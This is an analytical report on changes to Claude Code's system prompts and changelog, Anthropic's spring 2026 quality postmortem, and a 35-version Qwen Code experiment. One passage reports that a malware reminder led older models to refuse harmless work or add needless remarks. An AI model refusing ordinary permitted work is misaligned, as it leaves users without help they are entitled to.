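The most drastic change came in version 2.1.69, on 5 March 2026. It replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool, ToolSearch, which the model uses to look up other tools when it needs them. The request shrank from 77,601 characters to 20,380. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions a day later.

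Anthropic published about 100 changelog entries for version 2.1.69, including one about how many spaces appear while voice input warms up, but none about the switch to ToolSearch.

The first entry for 2.1.70 suggests why the definitions came back. Some users send their requests through a gateway, an intermediate server that often belongs to their company, and tool search was causing errors with these gateways. Anthropic made Claude Code detect them and stop using the part of tool search that they rejected. According to the documentation for Anthropic's software development kit, tool search then stayed off by default behind such gateways until version 2.1.304.

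The researchers had redirected Claude Code to their own server, so it probably treated them as users behind a gateway. If so, their requests again included the definitions, while most ordinary users' requests stayed shorter. A later entry also suggests that ToolSearch was still in use. On 7 March Anthropic removed a message that had been appearing after every ToolSearch call, which it would have had little reason to do if the tool were no longer used.

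If this is right, the 77% share is also too high for a typical user, because Claude Code would have held back some of the 20 definitions until the model searched for them. For the same reason, the test may overstate the request's overall growth. The changelog is therefore useful for correcting the test, although it does not list the original change.

The instructions about comments in code changed five times. They included "DO NOT ADD ANY COMMENTS unless asked" in 186 of the 493 captures, most recently in version 1.0.128. Since version 2.1.154, the instruction has been to match the amount of commenting in the code the model is working on. Someone comparing Claude's code from 2025 and 2026 could easily attribute a difference in commenting to a better model when it came from the changed instructions.

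Version 2.1.154 appears to be the 28 May 2026 release that introduced Opus 4.8 and shorter standing instructions for the newest models. Anthropic didn't say in that day's notes what it had cut from the instructions, and none of the listed changes concerns comments. Haiku, Sonnet and the older Opus models kept the longer instructions, so the old comment policy may still have applied to them. The researchers ran each version only with its default model, so their captures can't show whether it did.

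In all but one of the 493 captures, Claude Code instructed the model to add a line to its commits naming Claude as co-author. Researchers use that line to find pull requests from Claude Code on GitHub. OpenCode had a similar instruction until its developers removed it in August 2025, so a search for such lines would miss much of what people have since made with OpenCode. Counts of agent-written code can therefore depend on whether a tool description includes this instruction.

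Anthropic does log some changes to the instructions it gives the model. On 1 May 2026, for example, it reported removing a malware reminder that the model received with every file it read. The reminder had led older models to refuse harmless work or to remark that a file was not malware.

Developers of open-source agents often don't explain why they change the agents' instructions either. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the other four agents to the discussions and commit messages behind them. The developers had given a reason for changing the instructions themselves in only 48% of cases. Outsiders can't calculate a comparable figure for Claude Code because its commits are private.

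A captured request shows what the model received, but not whether the model did better work as a result. The study also leaves out everything after the first request, such as the contents of a skill that the agent loads halfway through a task.

For versions newer than those in the study, readers can compare the official changelog entries with marckrenn's public tracker of Claude Code's prompts and feature flags. The flags are worth following because they can change between releases.

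### Three quality problems in the spring of 2026

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. People who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

The first change, on 4 March, made medium effort the default. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent, but users soon noticed the difference. Anthropic added notices reminding them they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium.

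On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to save users money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model has its reasons for earlier edits available. The service also keeps a temporary copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. That copy expires by the time a session has been inactive for an hour, so Anthropic intended to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, Claude Code dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session.

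If a programmer returned from lunch to a half-finished repair, Claude could still see which files it had edited, but it kept losing its reasons for editing them, sometimes in the middle of a step. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

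The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid the bug in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it also added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and one showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

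The table shows whether a user who read the changelog could have learned of each problem.

| Change | Introduced | In the log? | Reversed or fixed | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | Partly (2.1.68) | 7 April, according to the postmortem | Yes, in two steps (2.1.94 and 2.1.117) |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | No | 10 April | No (2.1.101) |
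| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | No | 20 April | Apparently not (2.1.116) |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting, which users could control, and this is the only one of the three changes that it recorded in the changelog. But the entry for version 2.1.68 covered only Opus 4.6 on the Max and Team plans. The postmortem also lists Sonnet 4.6, and the later reversals show that Pro, Enterprise and API customers had been on medium effort too.

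The changelog describes the reversal more precisely than Anthropic's postmortem does. According to the postmortem, Anthropic undid the change on 7 April and had resolved everything by 20 April, in version 2.1.116. But the changelog entry for 7 April leaves out Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic lists their return to high effort on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 under version 2.1.117, released on 22 April. It may have raised the setting for them earlier through a feature flag. If it did not, these subscribers had the lower default for seven weeks rather than five.

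Nobody would expect the changelog to announce a bug that the developers hadn't noticed, but leaving out the fix is harder to excuse. Version 2.1.101, which contained the fix, has more than 40 entries, including one about a missing link in a report, but none about Claude losing track of its own reasoning. A user who had struggled with a forgetful agent for two weeks couldn't have learned from the changelog that the fault was real or that an update would fix it.

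While the bug was present, Anthropic put out ten other releases with more than 200 changelog entries. Counting entries would make that fortnight look productive, even though the agent was working worse for some users.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also plans to explain product decisions on X and in GitHub discussions. The explanations should help users, but they will leave more of Claude Code's history outside the changelog.

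### Thirty-five versions of Qwen Code

If Anthropic published the results of those tests for every version, outsiders could see whether the harness was improving. The closest substitute is an experiment on another coding agent, Alibaba's Qwen Code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive versions of it with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects.

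The success rate did not rise significantly over the 35 versions, and some early versions did better than later ones. Token use nearly doubled, though Paixão and colleagues, citing the same experiment, put the increase at about 70%. Since customers generally pay by the token, a user who kept the same model and updated the harness would have paid considerably more per bug fixed.

Versions with many new features tended to solve more tasks, though they also used more tokens. The correlation was moderate, at 0.44. Versions consisting largely of fixes tended to use more tokens without solving more tasks. Most entries in Claude Code's changelog since February 2026 have begun with fixes, and this result is a reason to doubt that a long list of them means a more capable agent. Many of those fixes are still worth having, but SWE-bench doesn't measure benefits such as closing a security hole or stopping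 the terminal from flickering.

Changes to how the harness manages the model's context were among those most often followed by worse results. Anthropic's reasoning bug was a fault in context management. Qwen Code's automated checks missed every drop in quality that the study documented, much as Anthropic's own checks missed its bug.

The experiment is good evidence that a harness can grow for months without solving more tasks, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Code, because Qwen Code is a different product with different developers. Anthropic also adjusts its harness before each new model comes out, so a test that uses the same model throughout could miss improvements that only help newer models.

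The tasks are a further limitation. Most are short repairs that give an agent little reason to start subagents or run work in the background, though much of Claude Code's development went into those features. With only 50 tasks, small effects are also hard to detect, because a 3% drop, like the one that led Anthropic to remove its instruction to be brief, would amount to one or two tasks.

Tests of the models track improvement that the changelog reduces to a line whenever a new model arrives. Anthropic's postmortem describes a very small test in which its automated reviewer re-examined the code that had caused the reasoning bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Independent groups compare models on a much larger scale. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it, and Epoch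 AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. These measures reveal much less about the harness, because a model's score doesn't show how well it would do in a particular version of Claude Code.
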